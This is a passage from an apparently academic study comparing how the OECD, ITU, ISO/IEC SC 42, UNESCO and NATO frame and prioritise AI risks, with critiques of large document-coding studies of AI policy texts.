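It is also easy to add a principle to a list, and delegates who must reach consensus often find it easier to accept one another's additions than to refuse them. A principle's presence on a list is therefore weaker evidence of a body's priorities than the space and instructions that follow. One of the OECD's five recommendations to governments concerns the labour market. UNESCO's text has whole chapters on culture, on gender, and on education and research. At least four of the nine outcomes that NATO set itself in 2024 are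 about getting AI into use (finding use cases, building it into defence planning, training a workforce and making systems work together). This emphasis matches each host's area of work fairly closely, even though the lists of principles do not.

Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that NATO had published only an official summary of its revised strategy, with few details. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure which risks the strategy emphasizes, and a risk missing from the summary may be in the full document.

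### What the 2024 revisions added

The OECD and NATO revised their texts within ten weeks of each other. Neither organisation's mandate had changed, but the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had put systems that generate text and images into wide use. Both organisations cited generative AI as a reason for revising their texts.

The NATO and OECD revisions share some additions. Both cover disinformation at greater length. In 2021 NATO worried mainly that enemies would use it to make the public distrust military AI. By 2024 the allies feared for elections, trust in institutions and the morale of "societies and militaries in times of conflict". OECD governments treated disinformation as a matter of human rights and democratic values, and wanted AI actors to address false information "while respecting freedom of expression". Both texts also added material on energy and the environment.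 The OECD made environmental sustainability an explicit aim. NATO listed the energy demands of AI alongside a possible shortage of public data for training models, which suggests it was more concerned with supply than with the climate.

We would expect this pattern under the narrower version of the mandate theory, in which events determine which subjects come up and the host institution determines how the body approaches them.

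In 2024 the OECD added a provision that people should be able to override, repair or shut down an AI system that risks undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". NATO's 2021 principle of governability already mentioned "disengagement or deactivation" of systems that behave in unintended ways. Much of NATO's wording came from the US Department of Defense, which in February 2020 adopted five ethical principles requiring AI systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO's clauses on reliability and governability follow the American ones closely, including the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences". The allies' main changes were to add lawfulness as a separate principle and to turn "equitable" into bias mitigation. The most distinctive safety clause in the NATO text is therefore better evidence of the influence of the United States, as lead state,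 than of NATO as host.

OECD (2024), the report on which ministers based their revision of the OECD Recommendation, contains a chart of governments' views on the top risks from advanced AI systems. But the revised Recommendation has no separate provision for such systems and covers them through its general language on misuse and safety.

### ITU after Bucharest

ITU's members have since adopted AI resolutions at two conferences below the level of the Plenipotentiary. The 2024 standards assembly in New Delhi adopted Resolution 101, on standards work. The November 2025 conference in Baku adopted another, listed in its documents as ITU's *New resolution on AI Technologies in Telecommunication Development* (2025). Egypt proposed it, and according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*, it directs ITU's development arm to provide technical assistance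 and training, chiefly to developing countries.

Asia-Pacific governments preparing for Baku considered a proposal that was closer to a safety text. *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector*, listed by the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity, would have had ITU's standards arm work to ensure "safety and trustworthiness", but only for AI in telecommunications. A contact at China Telecom led the proposal, and others in India, Malaysia and Iran assisted. Governments with quite different interests wrote all these texts, yet the texts stay within the scope that the Bucharest delegates set, which is some evidence that the host institution shapes the agenda.

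The Bucharest text came under more pressure at the 2026 Plenipotentiary in Doha. According to Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026), President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the US government would call AI "super intelligence" from then on, and that he hoped the world would follow. The American proposal for Doha would have made that change in Resolution 214, banned governance work and removed the references to shared concerns. The Council of the EU, by contrast, supported standards with a "human rights-based approach", but in the same sentence promised to stay "in line with the ITU mandate".

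Neither side wanted to change the mandate itself. The United States proposed no changes to ITU's Constitution or Convention in its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), arguing that members could change direction more efficiently by revising resolutions. In practice, the founding clause generally stays the same, and a government that wants a narrower or wider organisation negotiates over the resolutions beneath it. The Doha Final Acts were still closed to outsiders when CircleID reported on the conference, so the 2022 wording is the latest available for comparison.

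### Military use

None of the civilian organisations' main texts discussed here explicitly excludes military AI. The OECD's Recommendation never mentions military use, and its principles address "all AI actors", a phrase that would cover a defence ministry. UNESCO's Recommendation has no general exclusion either, and one of its provisions, that as a rule "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", bears directly on weapons. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, whatever its size or type, so an arms manufacturer could seek certification. ITU's Resolution 214 does not mention military use, though ITU's Constitution contains an old reservation that member states "retain their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations".

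Several related instruments explicitly exclude military or defence matters. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Under Article 3, matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the treaty. The article copies this wording from the organisation's 1949 Statute, which makes it the clearest case in the field of a founding mandate determining what an AI text may cover. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The UN General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI covers only systems "in the non-military domain".

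The OECD's AI text does not mention defence, although the aims in the organisation's Convention do not rule the subject out. The OECD's members include most of the world's large military spenders outside China, Russia and India. They presumably left defence out because economic and digital ministries wrote the text and because the same governments could discuss defence at NATO. This division of labour explains the omission at least as well as the influence of the host institution does. Governments that wanted to include countries outside NATO have also set up new venues, such as the summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023.

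The NATO strategies partly fill this gap, covering lawful use, testing before deployment, the ability to switch systems off, protection against tampering, and coherence between military and civilian standards. In the 2024 version, the allies added that responsible adoption should reflect the UN General Assembly's "landmark resolution on AI". This is probably the March 2024 resolution, which excludes military systems.

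Neither of NATO's public summaries mentions autonomous weapons or specifies how much control a person must keep over a decision to attack. The closest phrase is "appropriate human-machine interaction". NATO assesses the threat from other states' armed forces but sets no rules for them.

General-purpose AI makes the boundary between civilian and military uses harder to maintain. A company may build a model for office work, following the OECD's principles and holding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and then sell it to an army. In 2024, NATO listed the "technical and governance issues" of using civilian products for military purposes among the issues that merit attention. The civilian texts have no provision for this change of use, which leaves the ministry that buys the model to decide whether safeguards built for office workers still make sense on a battlefield.

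## What the bodies work on, from programmes, committees and publications

Work programmes and catalogues should show an organisation's priorities better than its adopted texts do, because each study, standard or conference takes months of work. If host institutions shaped agendas in the simplest way, the OECD would work on economics, ITU on networks, SC 42 on technical specifications, UNESCO on schools and culture, and NATO on armed forces. The records for 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this pattern, with some large exceptions.

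### The OECD

RePEc, a public index of economics research, lists the first 57 papers in the OECD's AI series. The series began in 2023 with eight papers, then added 22 in each of the next two years and five more by early 2026. Judging by their titles, 14 concern jobs, skills and wages, and 13 concern productivity, investment, markets or trade, which together make up just under half. Another 12 look at AI in a particular sector, mostly finance, government services and education. Ten cover definitions, principles, risk management and the future course of AI, four cover privacy, data and intellectual property, and four cover incidents in which AI caused harm or nearly did. A few papers could be classified differently (one on health workers fits under jobs or health), but economics would still be the largest category.

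Many of the economic papers make quantitative estimates. One from June 2025, summarised in a list for journalists (OECD, 2025), estimated that AI would add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over a decade in the G7 countries most exposed to AI and quickest to adopt it, with gains up to 50% smaller in several others. Paper 59 in RePEc's *Report NEP-AIN-2026-05-25* (2026) links the OECD's indicators of AI capabilities to particular occupations. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) warns of risks to competition but finds that specialised firms are still challenging the technology giants in foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build.

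Within economics, the series shifted from jobs towards productivity and markets. In 2024 it had eight papers on jobs and four on productivity and markets, and in 2025 it had four on jobs and seven on productivity and markets. The OECD's mandate covers both subjects and did not change, so something else must explain the shift. One possible cause is the G7, whose leaders in June 2025 repeated a commitment to develop a "blueprint" for AI adoption with the OECD.

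Member states also pay for parts of the programme directly. According to OECD (2025), German support "enables" the organisation to house a dedicated programme on AI in work, innovation, productivity and skills. The programme held its fifth international conference online from 30 March to 1 April 2026, with ten sessions (OECD, *AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills Conference 2026*). The OECD's *Introduction Day 3* lists sessions on whether AI makes firms and workers more productive and on how employers govern software that manages staff. The OECD would surely study AI and jobs without German money, but probably less. Its work on jobs, the part of its AI work that looks most like a host effect, is therefore partly the choice of Germany rather than of the lead state, the United States.

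Other institutions expect the OECD to do this work. In September 2026 a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly published a report on the future of work by the French member Marietta Karamanli (2026), *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*. Each report that treats the OECD as the authority on AI and jobs gives its officials another reason to keep specialising in the subject.

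Of the seven domains on the risk list, the series focuses most on socioeconomic harms. It covers privacy regularly. It covers discrimination less, mainly in papers on which workers AI affects most and on fairness in education. No title deals with misinformation or overreliance on chatbots, though the OECD published a long report on disinformation in 2024, outside the series, as part of its work on public governance.

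The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor covers more of the list. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the commercial service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then identifies which of the events involving AI meet the OECD's definitions of an incident or hazard. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a February 2026 paper, sorts the reports into 14 clusters, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each cluster's share of coverage over time.

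The monitor mainly measures what journalists report. The OECD accepts that the monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents, and a bank's faulty credit model is less likely to make the news than a fake video of a politician. A falling share can also mislead, since privacy's share could shrink simply because deepfake stories multiplied. But because editors rather than OECD economists choose the stories, the monitor includes harms that the paper series barely covers.

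### ITU

ITU's most visible AI work is its summit in Geneva, which mostly concerns uses of AI rather than risks. ITU's *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026) lists six strands for the 2026 programme: standards and policy, competitions, technology demonstrations, skills training, the arts, and quantum technology. Only the first deals mainly with risk, and its topics include the security of AI agents, testing and benchmarking, misinformation and deepfakes, and the energy that AI infrastructure needs. *Inside the AI for Good Global Summit 2026* (Bustos Iliescu, 2026) previews more than 50 exhibitors, whose products include self-steering wheelchairs, brain-computer interfaces for neurological patients and "social robots supporting emotional well-being". Emotional dependence on such a robot would fall under human-computer interaction on the risk list, but the advertised policy topics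 do not include that domain.

ITU counted over 12,000 participants from 177 countries at the AI for Good Summit, including those at the WSIS Forum, a UN meeting on digital development held the same week. Richardson (2026), in *AI for Good Summit in Geneva, Switzerland*, put attendance at the AI summit alone at about 4,000. She described the summit as more of an opportunity for companies, academics and countries to display their latest applications than the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which took place just before.

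A programme like this reflects the interests of sponsors and exhibitors as well as ITU's own. The two largest sponsors in 2026 were Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. A South Korean ministry and a Japanese ministry made up the next tier, and Google and TikTok were among the smaller partners. ITU introduced an entry fee that year, though member states, UN agencies and civil society groups still attended free, and it sold premium passes that promised better access to senior figures. It also launched a Global Commission co-chaired by Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. Salesforce sells AI agents, and ITU announced its group on agents at the same summit. Nothing suggests that Benioff asked for the group, but the overlap makes it hard to treat the programme as a record of ITU's own priorities.

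In *AI for Good 2026*, Seizo Onoe (2026), head of ITU's standards bureau, writes that connectivity "remains fundamental". He notes that only 32 countries have data centres specialised for AI, and that developing countries other than China have half the world's internet users but less than a tenth of its data centre capacity. The standards partnerships he describes cover robots and other machines that act in the physical world, ways to check that images and video are authentic, and uses of AI in health, farming, road safety and disaster response. ITU also runs a database of AI standards from seven bodies, including ISO and IEC.

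Governance is the exception. The 2025 AI for Good summit gave one whole day to AI governance and another to standards, according to Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2025*. ITU has also begun an Annual AI Governance Report, whose 2025 edition covers AI agents, safety and international coordination, topics well outside telecoms. In July 2026 the Global Dialogue took over part of this role, with ITU and UNESCO leading the coordination of its secretariat. ITU's *From principles to practice* (2026) then described ITU's own policy track as building on the Dialogue's work.

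The largest share of ITU's risk work deals with unequal access to AI, a socioeconomic harm. ITU also works regularly on deepfakes and network security, and to some extent on testing AI systems. Little of its risk work covers bias and discrimination.

### SC 42

The ISO/IEC subcommittee keeps the most complete agenda record of the five. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), which runs to September 2025, lists 40 published documents and 61 active projects, 17 of them new. It reports 75 national bodies, 49 as full participants and 26 as observers, and more than 800 experts. Five working groups do the main work, on foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases and computational approaches.

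In mid-2026 ISO's catalogue listed 43 published documents and 49 in preparation under SC 42's direct responsibility. The catalogue's limit to these projects may explain part of the gap between 49 and the earlier 61. Of the 49, 16 concern whether a system works reliably and safely, through performance measurement, robustness tests, benchmarks and functional safety (preventing faults from hurting anyone). Eight cover terms and definitions, and seven cover data and model engineering, such as how to run a model on limited hardware. Five cover people working alongside AI, including human oversight and "nudging", in which a system steers someone's choices. Three have ethics, societal concerns or bias in their titles. One covers removing personal identifiers from training data.

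System safety therefore dominates, as one would expect from engineers. Misuse appears mainly in a project on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. No title mentions misinformation or job losses. Security and privacy appear to receive little attention partly because ISO and IEC have another subcommittee for them, SC 27, with which SC 42 has a close liaison. Subjects are thus divided within the host as well as between hosts.

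The committee justifies its work partly by market growth. The plan cites a forecast that spending on AI will reach $632 billion by 2028 and promises standards that speed up adoption while ensuring it is responsible. This is close to ISO's statutory purpose of helping trade. But at its first meeting, in April 2018, the committee resolved to include societal concerns, and ISO's management board approved the change. The eight documents the committee published in the year to September 2025 include guides to unwanted bias, the environmental effects of AI systems, and assessing a system's impact on individuals and society.

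Outsiders can follow little of this work, because most of the standards cost money and ISO opens the committee's working documents only to people with an account. A title such as "Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems", a project in preparation, does not show which risks the experts chose or which they argued about and dropped.

The subgroups publish brief roadmaps that indicate how the experts rank subjects. The group on computational approaches places a "potential AGI related topic" five years or more away. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. For the next 12 months, the group planned work on measuring performance and making training and everyday use more efficient.

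### UNESCO

Much of UNESCO's work on AI ethics involves two tools that member states asked for in the 2021 Recommendation and that UNESCO published in 2023. One of them, the readiness assessment, covers a whole country. A local team, usually with an independent consultant, works through a questionnaire on topics including data protection law, the share of women in technical fields, the languages available online and access to electricity. Dozens of countries have completed or begun an assessment, with Chile among the first.

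The ethical impact assessment covers a single system and is mainly for officials who buy AI for public bodies. Its first questions are about what the system is for, whom it would affect and whether a simpler method would do. It then covers the principles in the Recommendation, such as fairness and human oversight. SC 42's 2025 guide to impact assessment serves almost the same purpose for any organisation that develops or uses AI. Two hosts have therefore produced similar instruments within two years, so the work is not strictly divided between them.

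Education is UNESCO's other large area. Its staff published guidance on generative AI in schools and research in 2023, and lists of the AI skills that students and teachers need in 2024. They have also given training materials to judges and court staff.

Among the risks of AI, UNESCO gives the most attention to discrimination, cultural loss and gaps between countries. It also regularly covers privacy and misinformation, and its work on schools raises over-reliance on AI. It gives little attention to technical failure. When it took up the testing of generative models in a 2025 red-teaming guide, it concentrated on the abuse of women and girls, a subject close to its long-standing work on gender equality.

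The published assessments are informative but not neutral. Governments volunteer for them and help carry them out, so the sample leaves out governments that don't want UNESCO to assess them. Each report also describes the country's problems in the questionnaire's categories, so if the questionnaire doesn't cover how a country would handle a dangerous failure in an imported model, no report will list that as a gap.

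### NATO

NATO's public record is the thinnest and most uneven. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board first met in February 2023 and began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which it planned to finish by the end of that year. The standard was meant to help companies and public institutions check their AI and data projects against international law and the alliance's values. NATO has announced little about the board's work since then, and nothing that would let an outsider work out how many systems it has examined.

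Adoption gets much more publicity. In April 2025 NATO announced that it had bought Maven Smart System NATO from Palantir, an American software company. The system combines intelligence and other battlefield data to help commanders plan operations and find targets. NATO stressed that the purchase took only six months from the statement of requirements. At the summit in The Hague that June, allied leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technologies into service within 24 months.

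It is unclear from these announcements whether the review board looked at Maven or what it could have changed. A certification process may have taken place in private, since NATO has good reasons not to publish the weaknesses of a system that helps to choose targets. Secrecy and public relations may therefore explain as much of the difference in publicity between buying and reviewing as any difference in effort does.

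NATO's public statements deal mainly with system failure, hostile use of AI and the security of its own systems. One of the board's six principles covers bias. The statements do not cover AI's effects on jobs outside the armed forces or members of the public trusting chatbots too much.

### The programmes on the common list

The table sorts the work described above into the seven domains. It covers only risks, so it understates how much of ITU's and NATO's effort goes into AI adoption.

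| Host | Most of the risk work | Some work | Little or nothing in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Socioeconomic harms, especially to jobs and competition | Privacy; discrimination; system failures, through incidents | Misinformation, misuse and human-computer interaction, outside the incidents monitor |
| ITU | Socioeconomic harms, especially unequal access | Misinformation (deepfakes); security; system testing | Discrimination; human-computer interaction |
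| SC 42 | System safety and failures | Human-computer interaction; discrimination; environmental harm | Misinformation; job losses; most security work, which SC 27 does |
| UNESCO | Discrimination; socioeconomic harms, including to culture | Privacy; misinformation; human-computer interaction, in schools | Technical failures; criminal misuse |
| NATO | Misuse by adversaries; system failures | Security of allied systems; bias | Socioeconomic harms; privacy; effects on the public |

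The hosts differ more in their programmes, committees and publications than in their adopted texts, where four of the five covered nearly every domain. This suggests that agreeing on a list of principles places few limits on what an organisation then does. Every domain has at least one host that works on it regularly, though a broad domain can still include a neglected risk.

### Early work and present work

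SC 42 offers the best comparison over time, because an archived copy of its page on the ISO site survives from December 2020. By then it had published six standards, most of them on big data, a programme inherited from an older group, and had 22 more in preparation. Thirty-one countries were full participants. By the middle of 2026 the number of published documents had grown sevenfold. The committee has the same five working groups and still writes the same kind of document, but it has spread into new industries and added joint groups with other committees on testing, health, functional safety, natural language processing, certification and finance. Eight outside organisations had formal liaison status in 2020, and 25 have it now, including UNESCO and the World Trade Organization. The ISO committees for cinematography and for lifts and escalators also follow its drafts.

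The OECD also kept its original subject while adding others. In 2018 its economists estimated that about 14% of jobs in member countries were highly automatable, and such studies remain the largest part of its programme. Work on incidents began later, with one paper a year in the main series: a survey of definitions in 2023, a definition in 2024, a common reporting framework in 2025 and an analysis of trends in 2026.

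ITU moved beyond telecoms early. In 2017 it held the first AI for Good summit, and its standards arm set up a group on machine learning for mobile networks, a telecoms subject. A year later it started a group on AI for health with the World Health Organization. UNESCO held a conference on AI in education in Beijing in May 2019, and six months later its member states commissioned the ethics text that extended its work to labour, health and the environment. NATO had no AI strategy until 2021, so it has hardly any early programme to compare.

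The hosts have mostly kept their core subjects and expanded outwards from them. The mandate theory predicts those core subjects well but is poor at predicting the expansion. However, AI spread into schools, hospitals and offices over the same years, so any organisation that followed the technology would have broadened its work. A stricter test is whether hosts treat a new subject differently when they take it up at about the same time.

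### AI agents under three hosts

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the OECD, ITU and SC 42 all took up AI agents.

On 13 February 2026 the OECD published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, by Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto. The paper compares existing definitions with the OECD's own definition of an AI system. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* (2026), all 18 sources reviewed mention objectives and outputs, but only four mention data. The paper distinguishes a single AI agent, which acts with some autonomy and uses tools to reach a goal, from agentic AI, in which several agents divide up a task and work on it over a long period with little supervision. It also describes four levels of autonomy, from lowest to highest: the system only recommends, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts without any human involvement.

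The rest of the paper is about uptake. It draws on a survey of more than 49,000 software developers, about half of whom use agents or plan to. Over 80% were concerned about security and privacy, and a similar share about accuracy. The paper calls for countries to collect comparable figures on job adverts, investment, research and incidents involving agents. The OECD's own summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, also calls for more data on real use, to find out where safeguards would work best.

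ITU approached agents from the network side. Onoe first observes that automated traffic now makes up more than half of all internet traffic, and his main concern is how a system can prove its identity and be trusted across borders. In SC 42, the data group planned to work on how agents manage context, the information they carry from one step of a task to the next. The group on use cases planned to look for projects on teams of people and agents within three years.

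The three hosts share many members, and the subject reached them at nearly the same time, so neither timing nor membership easily explains the differences. This is fairly good evidence for the narrower claim that a host influences how its staff and experts approach a risk. An agreed division of work could produce the same pattern, but the new ITU group's remit also covers whether agents behave in a trustworthy way throughout their lifecycle, which overlaps with SC 42's existing work on the AI lifecycle and reliability. ITU has a liaison seat in SC 42 and could have left that subject to SC 42.

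### Incidents and governance at large

The OECD's work on AI incidents looks odd for an economic organisation, since a simple reading of its mandate would leave counting accidents to a safety agency. OECD (2026) lists three AI papers for one week of February 2026, on possible paths of AI to 2030, on incidents and on agents. None is mainly about economics.

The OECD's work on incidents is less odd given the methods it uses. Its staff defined the term, built a common reporting format and then published trends, much as they would for unemployment. The OECD also had relevant experience from running a shared database of product recalls since 2012. None of the four papers' titles suggests an investigation into why a particular system failed, which is where an air accident investigator would begin. The host seems to have influenced the method more than the choice of subject.

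Under this defence, anything that officials can define and count belongs to the OECD, so the mandate theory rules nothing out and could explain work on AI and wildlife just as easily. The choice of incidents needs another cause. One may be money from outside the membership, since the McGovern Foundation, a private charity, supports the monitor. The work has also moved between hosts. According to the SC 42 plan, the subcommittee has accepted a project that the OECD proposed, but the plan does not name it. The project may well be a standard on the data to record about AI incidents, which entered the programme in the same period.

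ITU's work on governance is harder to reconcile with its mandate. In 2022, members confined its AI activities to its core competencies, but its staff devoted a whole day to governance in 2025, started an annual report on the subject and helped run a global dialogue on it.

These activities differ in who controls them. Member states negotiate ITU's resolutions line by line, and those texts have stayed close to telecoms. The secretariat organises the summit with Switzerland, sponsors and over 50 UN partners, and delegates do not vote on its programme. The work that members supervise least has moved furthest from the mandate, as Barnett and Finnemore's account of staff authority would predict. The American proposal to end ITU's governance work, filed before the Doha conference, suggests that at least one powerful member saw that work as unwanted independence.

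But staff ambition doesn't explain all of ITU's governance work. The part with the clearest official backing came from governments, because the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue. Most of those governments also belong to ITU, but foreign ministry diplomats represent them in New York, while telecoms officials wrote the narrow resolution in Bucharest.

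## What large counts of policy documents show

Sorting 57 OECD titles or 49 standards projects by hand depends a good deal on the sorter's judgement, and it compares different kinds of document, working papers and standards. Several research teams have instead coded whole sets of documents, in some cases hundreds of texts with the help of a language model. The results of a large count depend less on how anyone reads a single title, but heavily on which documents are included.

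### The Cambridge study

For *Moving beyond competition* (2024), the Cambridge researchers Turobov, Coyle and Harding collected 714 policy documents dated between 2016 and March 2024. Of these, 363 came from the OECD, 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization (WTO) and 63 from the UN. The researchers used ChatGPT to help produce codes and themes, which they reviewed by hand. They then drew a network joining organisations to themes. Larger points have higher "betweenness centrality", meaning they lie more often on the shortest path between other points. A theme scores highly if it links organisations that otherwise have little in common.

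Turobov and colleagues describe three phases. From 2016 to 2018 the documents were optimistic, and each organisation saw AI mainly through its own mandate: development at the UN, security at NATO, trade at the WTO and policy coordination at the OECD. Ethical principles spread between 2019 and 2021, and from 2022 the organisations wrote more about governance. Over time their themes began to overlap in three areas: principles and risk management, practical policy on matters such as cybersecurity, and uses of AI in sectors such as health and farming. The researchers conclude that the organisations complement one another, and they recommend cooperation on the environment, health, education, agriculture and cybersecurity.

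On this account, the host matters less as a subject matures. The study's appendix supports that only in part. For each of an organisation's themes, it either describes what the documents covered in each of the three periods or marks the entry "limited coverage". Counting those entries gives the following.

| Organisation | Documents | Themes | "Limited coverage" in the first period | "Limited coverage" across all periods |
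|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 363 | 17 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 51 |
| NATO | 145 | 20 | 13 of 20 | 18 of 60 |
| WTO | 143 | 22 | 7 of 22 | 9 of 66 |
| UN | 63 | 13 | 5 of 13 | 12 of 39 |

NATO and the WTO both started with narrow agendas. NATO's covered weapons, cyber threats and Russia, and the WTO's covered trade, customs and the screening of foreign takeovers. The WTO later added health, farming and help for developing countries. But most of NATO's additions, such as China, space, nuclear command and support for Ukraine, are still defence subjects, so its agenda stayed close to its mandate as it grew.

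The OECD does not fit this pattern, since all 17 of its themes, including education, health, farming and security, were already present in 2016–18. The UN does not fit very well either. Its early documents covered autonomous weapons, gender and human rights, and its 2017–18 entry for sustainable development reads "limited integration", although the UN supposedly began by seeing AI through development.

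The appendix better supports the idea that hosts focus on different aspects of the same subject. On health, the UN documents cover access to care and disease eradication. The WTO's cover technology transfer, the response to COVID-19 and drug discovery, and the OECD's cover diagnosis and health data governance. NATO's documents have no health theme.

### What went into the 714 documents

The OECD has nearly six times as many documents as the UN, which makes it more likely that at least one touches on any given theme. The table roughly fits this pattern, since the largest collection has no gaps and the smallest has the highest proportion of gaps, at 31%. NATO and the WTO have collections of almost equal size but very different numbers of gaps, so size cannot fully explain the gaps. It may still account for much of what Turobov and colleagues call the OECD's "most comprehensive institutional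 response".

Many of the documents are only partly about AI. The evidence quoted for the OECD includes a line from a paper on New Zealand's productivity about how few farm businesses there use fibre broadband. The WTO's themes include biofuels and the rollback of protectionism, and NATO's include how allies share defence costs. These topics are each organisation's ordinary business. If researchers code everything in a document that mentions AI, each host's themes will resemble its mandate even if its work on AI does not. This biases the study towards finding that organisations saw AI through their mandates, the finding most relevant to a host effect.

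The documents also differ in kind. Of the 19 quotations listed as evidence for NATO, 15 come from speeches, interviews and press appearances, whereas the OECD's come mostly from reports. Whatever their employer, a secretary general addressing cadets at West Point will talk about technological rivalry, and an economist writing a working paper will not. A fair comparison of hosts would have to compare speeches with speeches.

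Some of the quoted words are not those of the host institution or its staff. The UN quotations include letters from the Chinese and British governments, and several of the WTO quotations come from governments' reports on their own policies. The researchers write that the WTO "shows how" AI and blockchain improve efficiency in farming, but their source is the record of a meeting on cotton at which a speaker said that the EU would like to understand these technologies better.

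The appendix contains at least one clear timing error. It marks AI strategy at NATO as having limited coverage in 2019–21, although the allies adopted their strategy in October 2021 and the researchers quote from it.

The largest problem with the study's choice of organisations is that, of the five hosts, it counts only the OECD and NATO separately. ITU and UNESCO appear within the UN's 63 documents, for instance through a secretary-general's speech to ITU's AI for Good summit and a UNESCO report on technology in education. If ITU's agenda were narrow and UNESCO's broad, the UN's would look moderately broad. The study leaves out ISO and IEC.

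Turobov and colleagues also set out to find openings for cooperation, and their interpretation leans towards finding them. They read differences between organisations as complementary strengths and overlaps as convergence, so it is hard to imagine a result that would have counted against their interpretation. The differences could equally reflect a host effect or a deliberate division of labour, and a risk neglected by all four organisations would not show up as a problem. The appendix does not give the number of documents per theme, so readers cannot work out what share of its attention each organisation gave to each theme. The researchers have published the dataset, however, so someone else could do the count.

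In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) have since applied a similar method to 327 documents that other bodies produced from 2015 to 2024: 72 from APEC (the Asia-Pacific economic forum), 85 from ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian states), 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. All four bodies shared the same ten core themes, including gender equality, work, education and climate. The G20 shared them despite having no permanent secretariat, which is some evidence that staff do not decide which subjects come up.

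But the list also includes "policy development" and "digital transformation", which almost any intergovernmental body would write about. The documents differ in how they approach the same topic. On gender, the G20 documents encourage more women and girls to enrol in technical fields, while the African Union's stress bias in AI systems and equal opportunity for all Africans.

### Comparisons that hold the subject constant

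Another approach is to compare how organisations treat a single subject. *Governing AI in Education* (Chumachenko, Fitz-Gerald and colleagues, 2025) compares texts on AI in schools and universities from UNESCO, the OECD, UNICEF, the Council of Europe, the EU, the World Bank and standards bodies including ISO and IEC. The texts were published or updated between 2018 and September 2025. The paper's coding scheme, written in advance, covers ten topics, such as transparency, children's data, cheating, teacher training and procurement.

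The organisations largely agreed on wanting human-centred systems, respect for rights and protection for children's data, but their approaches to exams differed much more. UNESCO focuses on teaching, and its guidance encourages teachers to redesign assessment instead of relying on software that detects AI-written work. The OECD focuses on measurement, and its work covers whether digital assessments are valid and reliable, along with evidence on what different countries allow. The ISO/IEC standards focus on process, with controls on a system's performance and robustness and records that an auditor can check. The EU bans systems that infer emotions in education.

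The study looks only at education, so the difference cannot come from UNESCO writing more about schools. It could come from membership, since most OECD members are rich and most UNESCO members are not, or from the choice of texts. ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 are general standards that do not deal specifically with schools, and the researchers cite ISO's product pages for them, so the ISO/IEC entries may be based on summaries. The researchers also do not report a second coder. Because the study does not count documents or pages, it is better evidence of how hosts approach a subject than of how much attention they give it.

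Güzelergene, Cinar and Nayir (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, studied five reports on one subject, one each from UNESCO, the OECD, the European Commission, the European Parliament and the Council of Europe. Two of the researchers coded the texts independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. This is high, since kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect.

All five reports endorse transparency, responsibility and trustworthiness, but Güzelergene and colleagues find that each organisation puts these values into practice according to its mandate. UNESCO relies on education, training and respect for cultural differences. The OECD relies on voluntary coordination and the exchange of good practice, the EU bodies on regulation, and the Council of Europe on human rights law. The organisations also identify different obstacles. UNESCO cites incompatible cultures and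 legal systems, while the OECD cites unequal capacity among countries. The researchers call the distance between shared values and practice an "ethical implementation gap". *Comparative Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Policies of International Organizations* (Bayram Topçu and Akman, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the UN, UNESCO, the EU and the OECD.

High agreement between coders does not help if the documents are not comparable. The OECD text is a 2023 review of how countries had implemented principles from 2019, while UNESCO's is the 2021 Recommendation itself. Güzelergene and colleagues describe the OECD's distinctive contribution as practical attention to implementation, but they chose a report on implementation. If they had chosen the OECD's own Recommendation, they might have found it closer to UNESCO's. With one text per organisation, it is impossible to tell whether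 a difference comes from the host institution or from the type of document.

### The MIT and CSET map

None of these studies establishes how much attention to a risk is normal. The best-known attempt to classify AI governance documents by risk uses AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations and standards run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify more than 950 of its documents. According to CSET's summary, which has the same title, the researchers first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. An update, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, covers over 1,000 documents in the archive as of 23 March 2026. The risk categories are the 24 subdomains in MIT's list of seven domains.

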